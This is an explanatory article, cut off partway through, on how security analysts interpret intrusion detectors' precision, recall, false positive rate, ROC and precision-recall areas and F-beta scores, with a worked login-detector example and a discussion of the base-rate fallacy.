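# What a detector's past precision, recall and F-beta tell the analyst who reads its alerts

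## Which numbers describe how a detector has performed?

In computer security, a detector is a rule or model that examines a stream of events and raises an alert on those it classifies as suspicious. An event may be a log record, a login session or a whole machine. An analyst checks each alert and decides whether it points to an attack. Analysts often work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems.

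*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) divides intrusion detectors into two broad types. Signature detection looks for matches to descriptions of known bad behaviour, while anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Both types raise alerts on harmless events and miss some attacks. An organisation that counts these mistakes has a track record for its detector, which an analyst can consult when the next alert arrives. But a track record consists of several figures, and they can look very different for the same detector. For example, a detector can be 99.99% accurate even though about six in seven of its alerts are false.

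### From event to verdict

The login detector in *Hopper* (2021) is a fairly typical case. Its designers tested it on fifteen months of records from the file-storage company Dropbox. It looks for lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine logs in from it to others. Hopper links logins into paths, and fixed rules catch the paths on which somebody clearly switched to new credentials. When the logs leave that unclear, Hopper gives the path a score that reflects how unusual it is compared with paths from the past month.

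The threshold is the score at which an event becomes an alert. Hopper's users set it indirectly by choosing a daily alert budget. With a budget of five alerts a day, Hopper takes the 150 most suspicious paths of the previous 30 days and raises an alert on any new path that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. It also merges repeat alerts on the same path within a day. Other detectors have a fixed threshold, and a simple rule has no score because an event either matches it or doesn't.

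The alerts join a queue, where first-tier analysts either close them or escalate them to colleagues for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrong closure lets the attack carry on. The label an analyst gives an alert is the verdict. Some alerts never get one, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures this with the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reached a decision.

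### The four outcomes

An event is either malicious or benign, and the detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. *Testing* (Geer, 2014) explains them to security readers using medical tests. A true positive is a malicious event that raised an alert, and a false positive is a benign event that raised one. A false negative is a malicious event that raised no alert, and a true negative is a benign event that raised none.

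Suppose an organisation has 1,000,000 login sessions a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector raises 116 alerts, of which 16 are true and 100 are false, and misses the other four malicious sessions.

| | Malicious | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 true positives | 100 false positives | 116 |
| No alert | 4 false negatives | 999,880 true negatives | 999,884 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

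The figures are invented, though the rarity is not far-fetched: Axelsson also assumed 20 malicious records in a million for a small installation.

Anyone filling in such a table must first decide what counts as malicious, and that choice can affect the results more than anything else. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% were linked to a true attack, meaning one that compromised a system or did damage. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were benign triggers, alerts that correctly matched their rule but had a legitimate explanation. The share of "true" alerts was therefore one in ten thousand, or more than one in four if failed attempts count. In the login example, a benign trigger belongs among the 100 false alerts, because the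 session was harmless.

### Six ratios from one table

| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16 / 116 | 13.8% | What share of alerts were true? |
| False discovery rate | 100 / 116 | 86.2% | What share of alerts were false? |
| Recall | 16 / 20 | 80% | What share of malicious sessions raised an alert? |
| False positive rate | 100 / 999,980 | 0.01% | What share of benign sessions raised an alert? |
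| Negative predictive value | 999,880 / 999,884 | 99.9996% | What share of sessions without an alert were benign? |
| Accuracy | 999,896 / 1,000,000 | 99.99% | What share of all sessions did the detector sort correctly? |

Precision is the relevant number for an analyst reading an alert, because it measures how often the detector's past alerts turned out to be real. In the example, about one in seven did.

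The engineer who sets the threshold needs recall as well as precision, because precision leaves out the four missed sessions and recall includes them. The engineer also watches the false positive rate, which is the share of benign sessions the detector flags in reaching that recall. Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, so neither depends directly on how common attacks are. Precision uses both columns and falls as attacks get rarer. Engineers who want a single number often combine precision and recall into an F-beta score, in which beta sets the weight on recall.

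A manager planning staffing needs to know how many alerts the login detector raises, which is 116 a day. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, used a working rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, reviewing the detector's alerts takes nearly ten hours of analyst time each day. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% produces about 100 false alerts in a million sessions.

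The multiplication also depends on what one counts as an event. Erbacher counted each network packet. With 2.5 terabytes of inbound traffic a day and 0.37% of packets wrongly flagged, the result was about 443,000 false positives an hour, enough to occupy some 37,000 analysts on every shift. The staffing figure is best read as a warning about the choice of unit, since no SOC would give its staff one alert per packet, and Erbacher suggests merging repeated alerts as one remedy. The Hopper test has a milder version of the problem. Its reported false positive rate is 0.12% of the 2.9 million logins left after filtering, but the same 3,560 false positives are 0.0005% of the 714 million successful logins in the original data. Both denominators are valid, so to interpret the rate, a reader needs to know which one was used.

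Accuracy is the least useful of the six. A detector that never raised an alert would get 999,980 of the million sessions right, for an accuracy of 99.998%. The real detector scores lower because it makes 104 mistakes instead of 20. Erbacher attributes the problem to true negatives, which the formula weights the same as caught attacks even though correctly ignoring a harmless packet is worth nothing to the defender.

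Negative predictive value has a similar weakness at the level of sessions, where the silent detector would also score 99.998%. It is more informative during triage, where the unit is the alert and attacks are less rare. Tsegai and colleagues tested AI systems on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Closing all 1,247 would give a negative predictive value of only 82%, so good and bad triage can score differently.

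Their recall also differs from the detector's, because it is the share of attack alerts that triage passes on to an analyst. With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the best of the five standard approaches they tried dismissed 40.4% of attack alerts, while their own multi-agent design dismissed 3.1%. If first-tier triage in the login example dismissed 40% of the 16 true alerts, the organisation would act on fewer than half of its 20 malicious sessions, even though the detector's recall would still be 80%.

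### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold lets more events through as alerts. Recall can then only rise or stay where it was. Precision usually falls, because the extra events looked less suspicious to begin with and more of them are benign. For the login detector, three settings might look like this (the first and last rows are invented too):

| Threshold | Alerts | True | False | Precision | Recall |
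|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 32 | 12 | 20 | 37.5% | 60% |
| As in the example | 116 | 16 | 100 | 13.8% | 80% |
| Loose | 918 | 18 | 900 | 2.0% | 90% |

Going from the middle row to the last buys two more attacks for 800 more false alerts.

*Hopper* reports results on the Dropbox data for an older login detector, SAL, at two settings. The stricter one caught 156 of 327 attacks (47.7%) with 3,556 false positives over 396 days, about nine a day. The looser one caught 309 (94.5%) with 27,927, or about 71 a day. The stricter setting produced about 23 false positives per attack caught, and the looser one added about 159 for each of the 153 additional attacks. Hopper itself caught 309 attacks with 3,560 false positives, which no setting of SAL's thresholds in that test matched.

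All but one of the 327 attacks were simulations that the researchers inserted into the logs, since Dropbox had found no real lateral movement. The recall figures therefore apply to the kinds of attack the researchers thought to simulate. A precision figure from this test would mean very little, because it would depend mostly on how many attacks they chose to insert.

When a detector produces no score, the wording of its rules affects the trade-off between precision and recall, as a threshold does for other detectors. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), on the design of network detection rules, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload. Rule writers believe such rules catch more.

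Geer and Roytman argued in *Remember the Recall* (2018) that a detector's threshold should favour recall. Their reasoning was that attacks are rare and a person checks what the machine flags, so the machine should miss as few attacks as possible. This is persuasive as long as analysts can keep up with the alerts, because a detected attack counts towards recall even if nobody opens the alert, and an unopened alert doesn't help the organisation. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. Software handled some of these automatically, but the team could not have checked the rest one by one.

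Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold, so a track record has to state which threshold was used. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which summarizes how well the detector's scores separate attacks from benign activity across all thresholds. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), on detectors for industrial machinery, cautions that ranking measures like this do not directly describe how the resulting alarms behave in operation. The point at which the threshold was chosen also matters. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for industrial control systems, warns about thresholds that researchers pick after looking at the test data. Good figures may then be due more to the choice of threshold than to the detector.

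### Alerts per day and time to detection

None of the six ratios accounts for time. Recall, for example, counts an attack caught within a minute the same as one caught after three weeks. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* criticizes precision, recall and F1 (the F-beta score that weights precision and recall equally) for this omission, noting that detectors with similar F1 scores can differ substantially in delay and in the burden of alarms. It recommends that evaluations also consider detection delay, false alarms per unit of time and alerts per attack, and finds that researchers rarely report them.

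Engineers who monitor systems for outages have long treated time as part of an alert's quality. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts on reliability targets, lists detection time and reset time alongside precision and recall. Reset time is how long an alert keeps firing after someone has fixed the problem. Published figures on how long it takes to detect and investigate intrusions tend to be coarse. Yang and colleagues found that the SOC detected 66% of true attacks on the same day, and that investigation took 53 days on average.

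Long alarms can make even recall misleading. An alarm that sounds all afternoon overlaps every attack that afternoon, so if any overlap counts as a detection, the detector gets credit for all of them. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* therefore also uses a stricter count, in which one alarm episode can match only one attack, and reports the share of time outside the labelled attack actions that the detector spends in alarm. The stricter count is deliberately harsh and would be unfair to a detector that correctly stays on through one long campaign, so the paper doesn't propose it as a universal rule.

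### The trouble with "false alarm rate"

The table of ratios leaves out "false alarm rate", a very common term. In some papers it means the share of benign events that raised an alert, and in others it means the share of alerts that were false. For the login detector, the first is 0.01% and the second is 86.2%.

Axelsson defines "false alarm rate" in the first sense but a page later writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which only makes sense in the second. Erbacher looked through intrusion-detection papers, many of them from the first pages of a 2019 web search, and found both meanings and some stranger ones. Several papers defined the false alarm rate as the share of attacks that the detector missed, although a missed attack raises no alarm. "Detection rate" usually meant recall but sometimes precision. Erbacher also found a survey that compared detection rates from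 three papers that had each calculated them differently.

Weather forecasters also sometimes confuse "false alarm rate" with "false alarm ratio". *False alarms and close calls* (2007) gave the US "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that no tornado followed about three warnings in four. Its correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), said the term should have been "ratio". The correction also reported that 10 of 26 articles using either term in the field's journals departed from the accepted definitions. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* now warns readers not to confuse the two.

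"False positive rate" is safer, but papers still define it differently. *A Comparative Study of Recent Advances in Internet of Intrusion Detection Things* (2026) gives it the standard meaning, a share of benign events, and lists "false alarm rate" as a synonym. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* calculates it among alerts only, as the share of benign alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious. Erbacher would drop "false alarm rate" and "detection rate" and have authors print their formulas and the raw counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

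From here on, "false positive rate" means the share of benign events that raised an alert, and "false discovery rate" means the share of alerts that were false.

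## Why are most alerts about rare events false, even from an accurate detector?

The login detector flags only one benign session in 10,000 and catches 80% of malicious ones, yet about six in seven of its alerts are false. There are 49,999 benign sessions for every malicious one, so a tiny fraction of the benign sessions can outnumber a large fraction of the malicious ones. The share of all events that are malicious is called the base rate, and ignoring the base rate when judging an alert is the base-rate fallacy.

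Axelsson introduces the base-rate fallacy with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson admits to being surprised by this. In *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, Mike (2022) found that about a third of students in an introductory machine-learning course misjudged an algorithm's performance because they neglected the base rate.

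### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem turns the probability of an alert given an attack (recall) into the probability of an attack given an alert (precision). Out of all events, the share that are malicious and raise an alert is recall × base rate. The share that are benign and raise an alert is false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

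precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the login detector, true alerts make up 0.8 × 0.00002 of all logins, or 16 in a million. False alerts make up 0.0001 × 0.99998, or about 100 in a million. Precision is therefore 16/116, or 13.8%.

The same relationship is simpler in odds:

odds that an alert is true = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (recall / false positive rate)

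Before anyone knows whether a session raised an alert, the odds that it is malicious are 1 to 49,999. These are the prior odds. The detector is 8,000 times as likely to flag a malicious session as a benign one (0.8/0.0001), and this number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.16 to 1 that a flagged session is malicious, or a probability of about 14%.

The login detector's likelihood ratio of 8,000 is very high (the medical test's is 99), but it would need to be 49,999 for an alert to be as likely true as false. Better recall can't raise the ratio that far. Catching all 20 malicious sessions would only increase precision to 16.7%, whereas halving the false positive rate would increase it to 24%. To reach 90% precision at its current recall, the detector would have to produce fewer than two false alerts a day among nearly a million benign sessions.

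### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this calculation to a hypothetical small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The installation produces a million audit records (log entries) a day. Two attempted intrusions a day affect ten records each, so twenty records in a million are malicious, the same base rate as in the login example.

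| False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | about 2% |

The 1999 paper prints the first result as "0.66%", which should be 0.66. A 30-point drop in recall lowers precision by only 8 points, while a hundredfold increase in the false positive rate reduces precision almost to zero. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks, and that the installation needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 or lower.

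The longer version of 2000 compared this target with published test results. The anomaly detectors missed it by at least a factor of ten, and the largest shortfall among all the systems was a factor of a thousand. At those rates, between one alert in ten and one in a thousand would be true. A few systems came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation made its detectors look better than they were, because the benign background traffic apparently did not change between the training and test data.

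Axelsson's conclusion depends heavily on how often intrusions occur. Nobody had measured this, and Axelsson called the probabilities subjective. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the installation gets one false alarm a day by Axelsson's count. If the detector also catches two intrusions a day, two alerts in three are true, but if there is only one intrusion a year and the detector catches it, one alert in 366 is true. Two attempted intrusions a day is a plausible guess, but successful ones are far rarer. In the supercomputing centre's data that Yang and colleagues analysed, alerts from failed attempts outnumbered those from true attacks by more than 2,000 to one. So the target of 1 in 100,000 applies only to the base rate Axelsson assumed, and an organisation that cares only about successful attacks needs a much lower false positive rate.

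The argument is well known in security research, but the mistake persists. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of them. Of the researchers who wrote those papers and replied to a survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field. The paper gives the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. When there are 100 benign events for every malicious one, this detector raises 100 false alerts for every 99 true ones.

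### What counts as one event

Axelsson's calculation takes the base rate from single records but counts false alarms in "events" of ten records each, of which there are 100,000 a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore produces one false alarm a day instead of ten. Precision is the same either way, as long as false alarms, like intrusions, come in groups of ten records.

A detector's precision can depend on whether it is counted by record or by alert. Suppose the detector judges single records and flags all twenty records from two intrusions, along with ten harmless records scattered across the day. Counted by record, precision is 20/30, or 67%. But if software groups the records from each intrusion into one alert, the analyst sees two true alerts and ten false ones, and precision is 17%. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and left it to future work.

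Grouping alerts by cause can also raise precision. If the login detector's 100 false alerts all came from five misconfigured backup scripts, and its 16 true ones from two intruders, grouping would leave seven alerts, two of them true. Precision would rise from 14% to 29% without any change to the detector.

In logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the share of malicious events depends on which events are counted. The logs cover 58 days on a network of about 16,000 machines, during which a red team (testers playing the part of attackers) broke in. *Lateral Movement Detection Using User Behavioral Analysis* (2022) counts 1.05 billion authentication events and gives the malicious share of the data as 0.0000713%, or about one in 1.4 million. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, counts only remote logons from the test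 period, of which 702 out of 369,569,626 are malicious, or about one in 526,000. With the same recall and false positive rate, the odds that an alert is correct would be 2.7 times better on the second count.

All the labelled logons in the dataset belong to one simulated intrusion, so the dataset contains only one attack if we count by incident. This also affects recall, because, as Larroche points out, catching half of these logons does not necessarily mean missing half of all intrusions. An analyst who investigates one suspicious logon may uncover the rest.

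Researchers have sometimes made the test easier by leaving events out. The original test of Argus, a detector that represents a network as a graph of connections between machines, gave an average precision (the mean of precision over all levels of recall) of 32.27% on the Los Alamos data. That test used only the first 14 days and only logons made with NTLM, one of several Windows authentication methods. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) explains that the red team's logons happened to coincide with NTLM events, so excluding other methods removes benign events and makes the attacks easier to find. Cutting the later weeks has a similar effect, because the last four contain no attacks. When Larroche put these events back and scored every logon separately, Argus's average precision fell to 0.09%.

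The most useful unit for an analyst to count is whatever arrives in the queue as one alert, because each alert takes time to check. Another sensible unit is whatever needs fixing, such as a user's machine. *Decision-forest voting scheme for classification of rare classes in network intrusion detection* (2021) describes a model that classifies individual web-proxy log entries, but it reports precision as the share of flagged users who are truly infected. A team that cleans up one user's machine at a time would find that more helpful than a figure per log entry. The base rate and the false positive rate have to use the same unit, whichever one an organisation picks.

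### Why accuracy rewards silence

The login detector is slightly less accurate than one that never raises an alert. Relative to that silent detector, each true alert adds one correct classification and each false alert removes one, so a detector is more accurate only if more than half of its alerts are true. The login detector raises 16 true alerts and 100 false ones, so it classifies 84 fewer sessions correctly than the silent detector.

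Researchers have long known that accuracy misleads when one class is rare, but many use it anyway. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, cite a review in which 201 of 517 papers on such problems used accuracy. They also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the common class.

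### ROC curves, precision-recall curves and a dispute

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. AUC usually means the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious event scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing therefore gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. The area doesn't depend on the base rate because neither recall nor the false positive rate does.

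In Larroche's test, Argus had a ROC area of 98.44%, which means that the average malicious logon outscored 98.44% of the benign ones. The other 1.56% amounts to about 5.8 million benign logons with higher scores. With so many benign logons ranked above the attacks, Argus had an average precision of only 0.09%. That is still several hundred times better than a random ordering, so Argus had learned something about the attacks, but far too little to be useful to an analyst working down the list.

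Most of the ROC area also comes from thresholds that no security team would use. Brabec and Machlica put the highest tolerable false positive rate in network intrusion detection at about 1 in 10,000, which makes the other 99.99% of the horizontal axis irrelevant, even though it accounts for most of the area. In their example, one detector has a 5% larger total area, but the other does better at tolerable false positive rates.

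A precision-recall curve replaces the ROC curve's false positive rate with precision. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for using it when positives are rare. In one simulation they gave a classifier 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At a threshold that caught 500 positives, there were 160 false positives with the smaller set of negatives and 1,600 with the larger. The point on the ROC curve was the same, but precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also re-tested software that searches for microRNA genes, on data with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The tool with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. Another tool, with a ROC area of 0.772, had twice the precision-recall area.

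The area under the precision-recall curve has since become the commonly recommended measure for rare events. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, calls it the preferred measure under heavy imbalance. Two papers from 2024 dispute this advice.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, object to the claim that rarity inflates the ROC area. In their simulations, the ROC area stayed the same at every base rate, while the precision-recall area changed drastically for the same classifier. They add that a ROC curve conceals nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from any point on it. This is correct, and the calculation is the same as for the login detector. But the reader has to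 know the base rate and do the arithmetic, and the fallacy is leaving out that step.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and identify what separates the two areas mathematically. Set the threshold at the score of each malicious event in turn, and take the average over all of them:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

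precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false positive rate / alert rate)

The alert rate, which is the share of all events above the threshold, is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight. Suppose an engineer improves the detector so that a malicious event swaps places with the benign event just above it. The ROC area rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the swap happens, but the precision-recall area rises more if the swap is near the top.

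McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on rarity alone. They recommend the ROC area when missed cases are the main concern, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top candidates get a follow-up, as when chemists select molecules for costly laboratory tests. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation for the claim.

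A SOC that can check only a limited number of alerts is more like the chemists, and its analysts' limited time is a good reason to use the precision-recall area in security. But *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ranking of two detectors on this measure can reverse when the base rate changes, in their example between one malicious event in ten and one in a thousand. If a test set has a larger share of attacks than real traffic, the detector that scores higher on it may therefore be the worse one in use.

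A ROC area limited to low false positive rates avoids that problem, and both Arp and colleagues and Richardson and colleagues suggest it. The limit has to suit the field. Richardson and colleagues use 10% in their simulations, which would allow 100,000 false alerts a day in the login example, while Brabec and Machlica's limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow 100. These areas are mainly useful for choosing between detectors. Once a detector runs at a fixed threshold, an analyst can calculate its precision from the base rate and its recall and false positive rate at that threshold.

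### Restating precision for another base rate

Test sets often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Erbacher mentions one in which attacks made up 40% of the data. Suppose researchers test the login detector on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign sessions. With the same recall and false positive rate as before, they should expect 8,000 true alerts and one false one. Precision rises from 13.8% to 99.99%, but accuracy drops from 99.99% to 90% because missed attacks now make up 10% of the data.

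Brabec and Machlica give a formula for converting such a result to a realistic base rate:

restated precision = (m × true positives) / (m × true positives + n × false positives)

Here m is the field base rate divided by the test base rate, and n is the field's benign share divided by the test set's benign share. For the login detector, m is 0.00002/0.5, or 0.00004, and n is 0.99998/0.5, or about 2. Multiplying the 8,000 true positives by m gives 0.32, and multiplying the single false positive by n gives about 2, so the restated precision is 0.32/2.32, or 13.8%.

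The restated precision is unreliable because it depends on a single false positive. If the researchers had seen two, it would be 7.4%. They would see none in about 37% of such tests, and the formula would then give 100%. A test with 10,000 benign sessions is too small to measure a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. With a million benign sessions, they could expect about 100 false positives, and chance would typically change the measured rate by only about a tenth.

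Brabec and colleagues work out how errors in the estimates of recall and the false positive rate carry over to precision. In one of their examples, recall is 60%, give or take 6 points, and the false positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.05 points, which is half the rate itself. By their formulas, the true precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66% at a base rate of about one in 690.

Some researchers instead discard test data until the malicious share matches the share in the field. Brabec and colleagues advise against this because it throws away the examples that make the estimates reliable. They showed this with an image classifier looking for agama lizards, which appeared in one image in a thousand. To imitate a base rate of one in a hundred, they repeatedly cut the data down to 5,000 images, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably from one random selection to the next. Keeping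 all the images and applying the formula avoids this extra noise.

The formula changes only the base rate and assumes that recall and the false positive rate will be the same in the field as in the test. That assumption fails if the test events are unlike real ones. Arp and colleagues tested Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on two datasets with the same proportion of malware. Recall was 96.4% when the benign apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, but 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from.

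## What does an F-beta score measure, and when is it useful?

F-beta combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers use it to rank detectors and pick thresholds when one option has better precision and another has better recall. They choose beta beforehand, and a larger beta gives recall more influence:

F-beta = ((1 + beta²) × precision × recall) / (beta² × precision + recall)

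The same formula in counts is:

F-beta = ((1 + beta²) × true positives) / ((1 + beta²) × true positives + beta² × false negatives + false positives)

The most common version, F1, sets beta to 1. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of alerts and malicious events. The login detector had 16 true positives, 116 alerts and 20 malicious sessions, so its F1 is 32/136, or about 0.24.

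| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | (1.25 × 16) / (1.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 4 + 100) | 0.17 |
| F1 | (2 × 16) / (2 × 16 + 4 + 100) | 0.24 |
| F2 | (5 × 16) / (5 × 16 + 4 × 4 + 100) | 0.41 |

The score rises with beta because the detector's recall (80%) is much higher than its precision (13.8%).

### Why not take an ordinary average?

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. It lies closer to the smaller of the two, so excellent recall can't make up for terrible precision.

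An ordinary average of precision and recall lets high recall make up for very low precision. The login detector's average would be 0.47. A detector that flagged every session would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.002%, for an average of 0.50, so it would score higher than the login detector while sending the analysts a million alerts a day. Its F1 would be 0.00004.

### What beta means

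The score comes from research on document search. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen derived it in the 1970s and presented it in the textbook *Information retrieval*, in the form of an "effectiveness" measure E, which equals 1 − F-beta. Van Rijsbergen wanted a measure for a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision", and defined importance through trade-offs. Beta is the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in either is worth the same. (The book prints this ratio upside down, but its formula only works with recall on top, which is how the programming-tutorial site Baeldung gives it.)

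When recall is 80% and precision is 40%, for example, an extra percentage point of either raises F2 by the same amount. If precision is below 40% at that recall, an extra point of precision raises F2 more. The login detector's recall is 5.8 times its precision, so an extra point of precision raises its F2 about eight times as much as an extra point of recall. The common description of F2 as favouring recall is therefore misleading for a detector like this one.

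Beta matters most when two detectors have opposite strengths:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

A and B have the same F1 score, although B misses a tenth of the attacks and A misses half. A scores higher on F0.5, and B scores higher on F2. For this reason, Christen, Hand and Kirielle advise researchers in *A Review of the F-Measure* (2023) to always report precision and recall alongside the score.

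Van Rijsbergen justified the shape of the formula by assuming that a user might be willing to give up one unit of precision for one unit of recall, but would be less willing to make the same trade again. The harmonic mean fits this assumption. Christen and colleagues point out that the geometric mean (the square root of precision times recall) does too, and they consider the choice between the two arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen had already conceded that his argument does not lead to a unique measure.

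The organisers of the fourth Message Understanding Conference, a 1992 competition in extracting facts from text, adopted the score and called it the F-measure, apparently because they confused it with a different function, F, in van Rijsbergen's book. According to Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, the next conference made error rates its official metrics and kept recall and precision only as unofficial ones. By then the score was spreading to other fields. Christen and colleagues traced its use in text classification, computer vision and medicine and found that researchers rarely explained why it suited their problem. Most papers on rare classes set beta to 1.

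### The missing true negatives

The F-beta formula leaves out true negatives, which is a common complaint about the score. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls it unsuitable for most purposes. Christen and colleagues give the example of a cancer test, where it matters a great deal to healthy people that the test correctly clears them.

The complaint has less force in intrusion detection. *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007), a blog post about language processing, argues that it makes sense to ask someone to find the names in a text but not the non-names. Similarly, a security team uses its detector to find attacks. The harmless sessions that take up the team's time are the 100 false alerts, which F-beta counts.

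The usual alternative for people who want true negatives included is the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is the correlation between the detector's decisions and the truth, and runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right):

Matthews = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is calculated from the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) describes a proposal to use it instead of F1, on the grounds that F1 can mislead when one class is rare.

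But switching to the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) makes the least difference when the events being detected are rare. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) shows that as true negatives become very numerous, the MCC approaches that geometric mean, which, like F-beta, ignores true negatives. With a million logins a day, the two are practically equal, and for the login detector both are 0.332.

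### The base rate again

F-beta is calculated from precision, so it changes with the base rate. The login detector's F1 would be 0.89 on the balanced test set described earlier, but it is 0.24 in the field. The Matthews coefficient has the same problem, falling from 0.82 to 0.33.

The F1 of a detector that flags everything also depends on the share of events that are malicious. Christen and colleagues calculate that it is 0.67 when half are malicious and 0.33 when a fifth are. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore lower than flagging everything would score on a balanced test set, but it would be remarkable for the login detector.

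A low base rate also reduces the influence of beta. Among detectors tested on the same data, F-beta gives the same ranking as this simpler ratio:

true positives / (false positives + beta² × malicious events)

If false positives greatly outnumber beta² times the malicious events, the second term hardly matters and the ranking follows precision. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck prove that, in the limit as positives become vanishingly rare, every F-beta ranks detectors by precision and ignores recall. By contrast, on the leaderboard of a medical-imaging challenge with 16 entries, they found that any beta above 1.51 produced exactly the same ranking as recall alone.

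Piérard and colleagues define the best compromise as the F-beta ranking midway between the precision ranking and the recall ranking, where distance is the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into another. In the medical-imaging challenge, this meant a beta of 0.43. Across 53 real sets of about 60 results each, F1 agreed with the best compromise on an average of 78% of the pairs that precision and recall put in opposite orders, and on only 52% in the worst set. This is good evidence that F1 isn't a neutral middle between precision and recall. It is weaker support for using their beta in security, because a beta calculated this way depends on which other detectors were compared and ignores the harm a missed attack does.

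### Weights that depend on the detector

David Hand and Peter Christen raised a different objection while studying record linkage, the task of deciding which records in two databases refer to the same person. Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, rewrite F1 as a weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision

w = malicious events / (malicious events + alerts)

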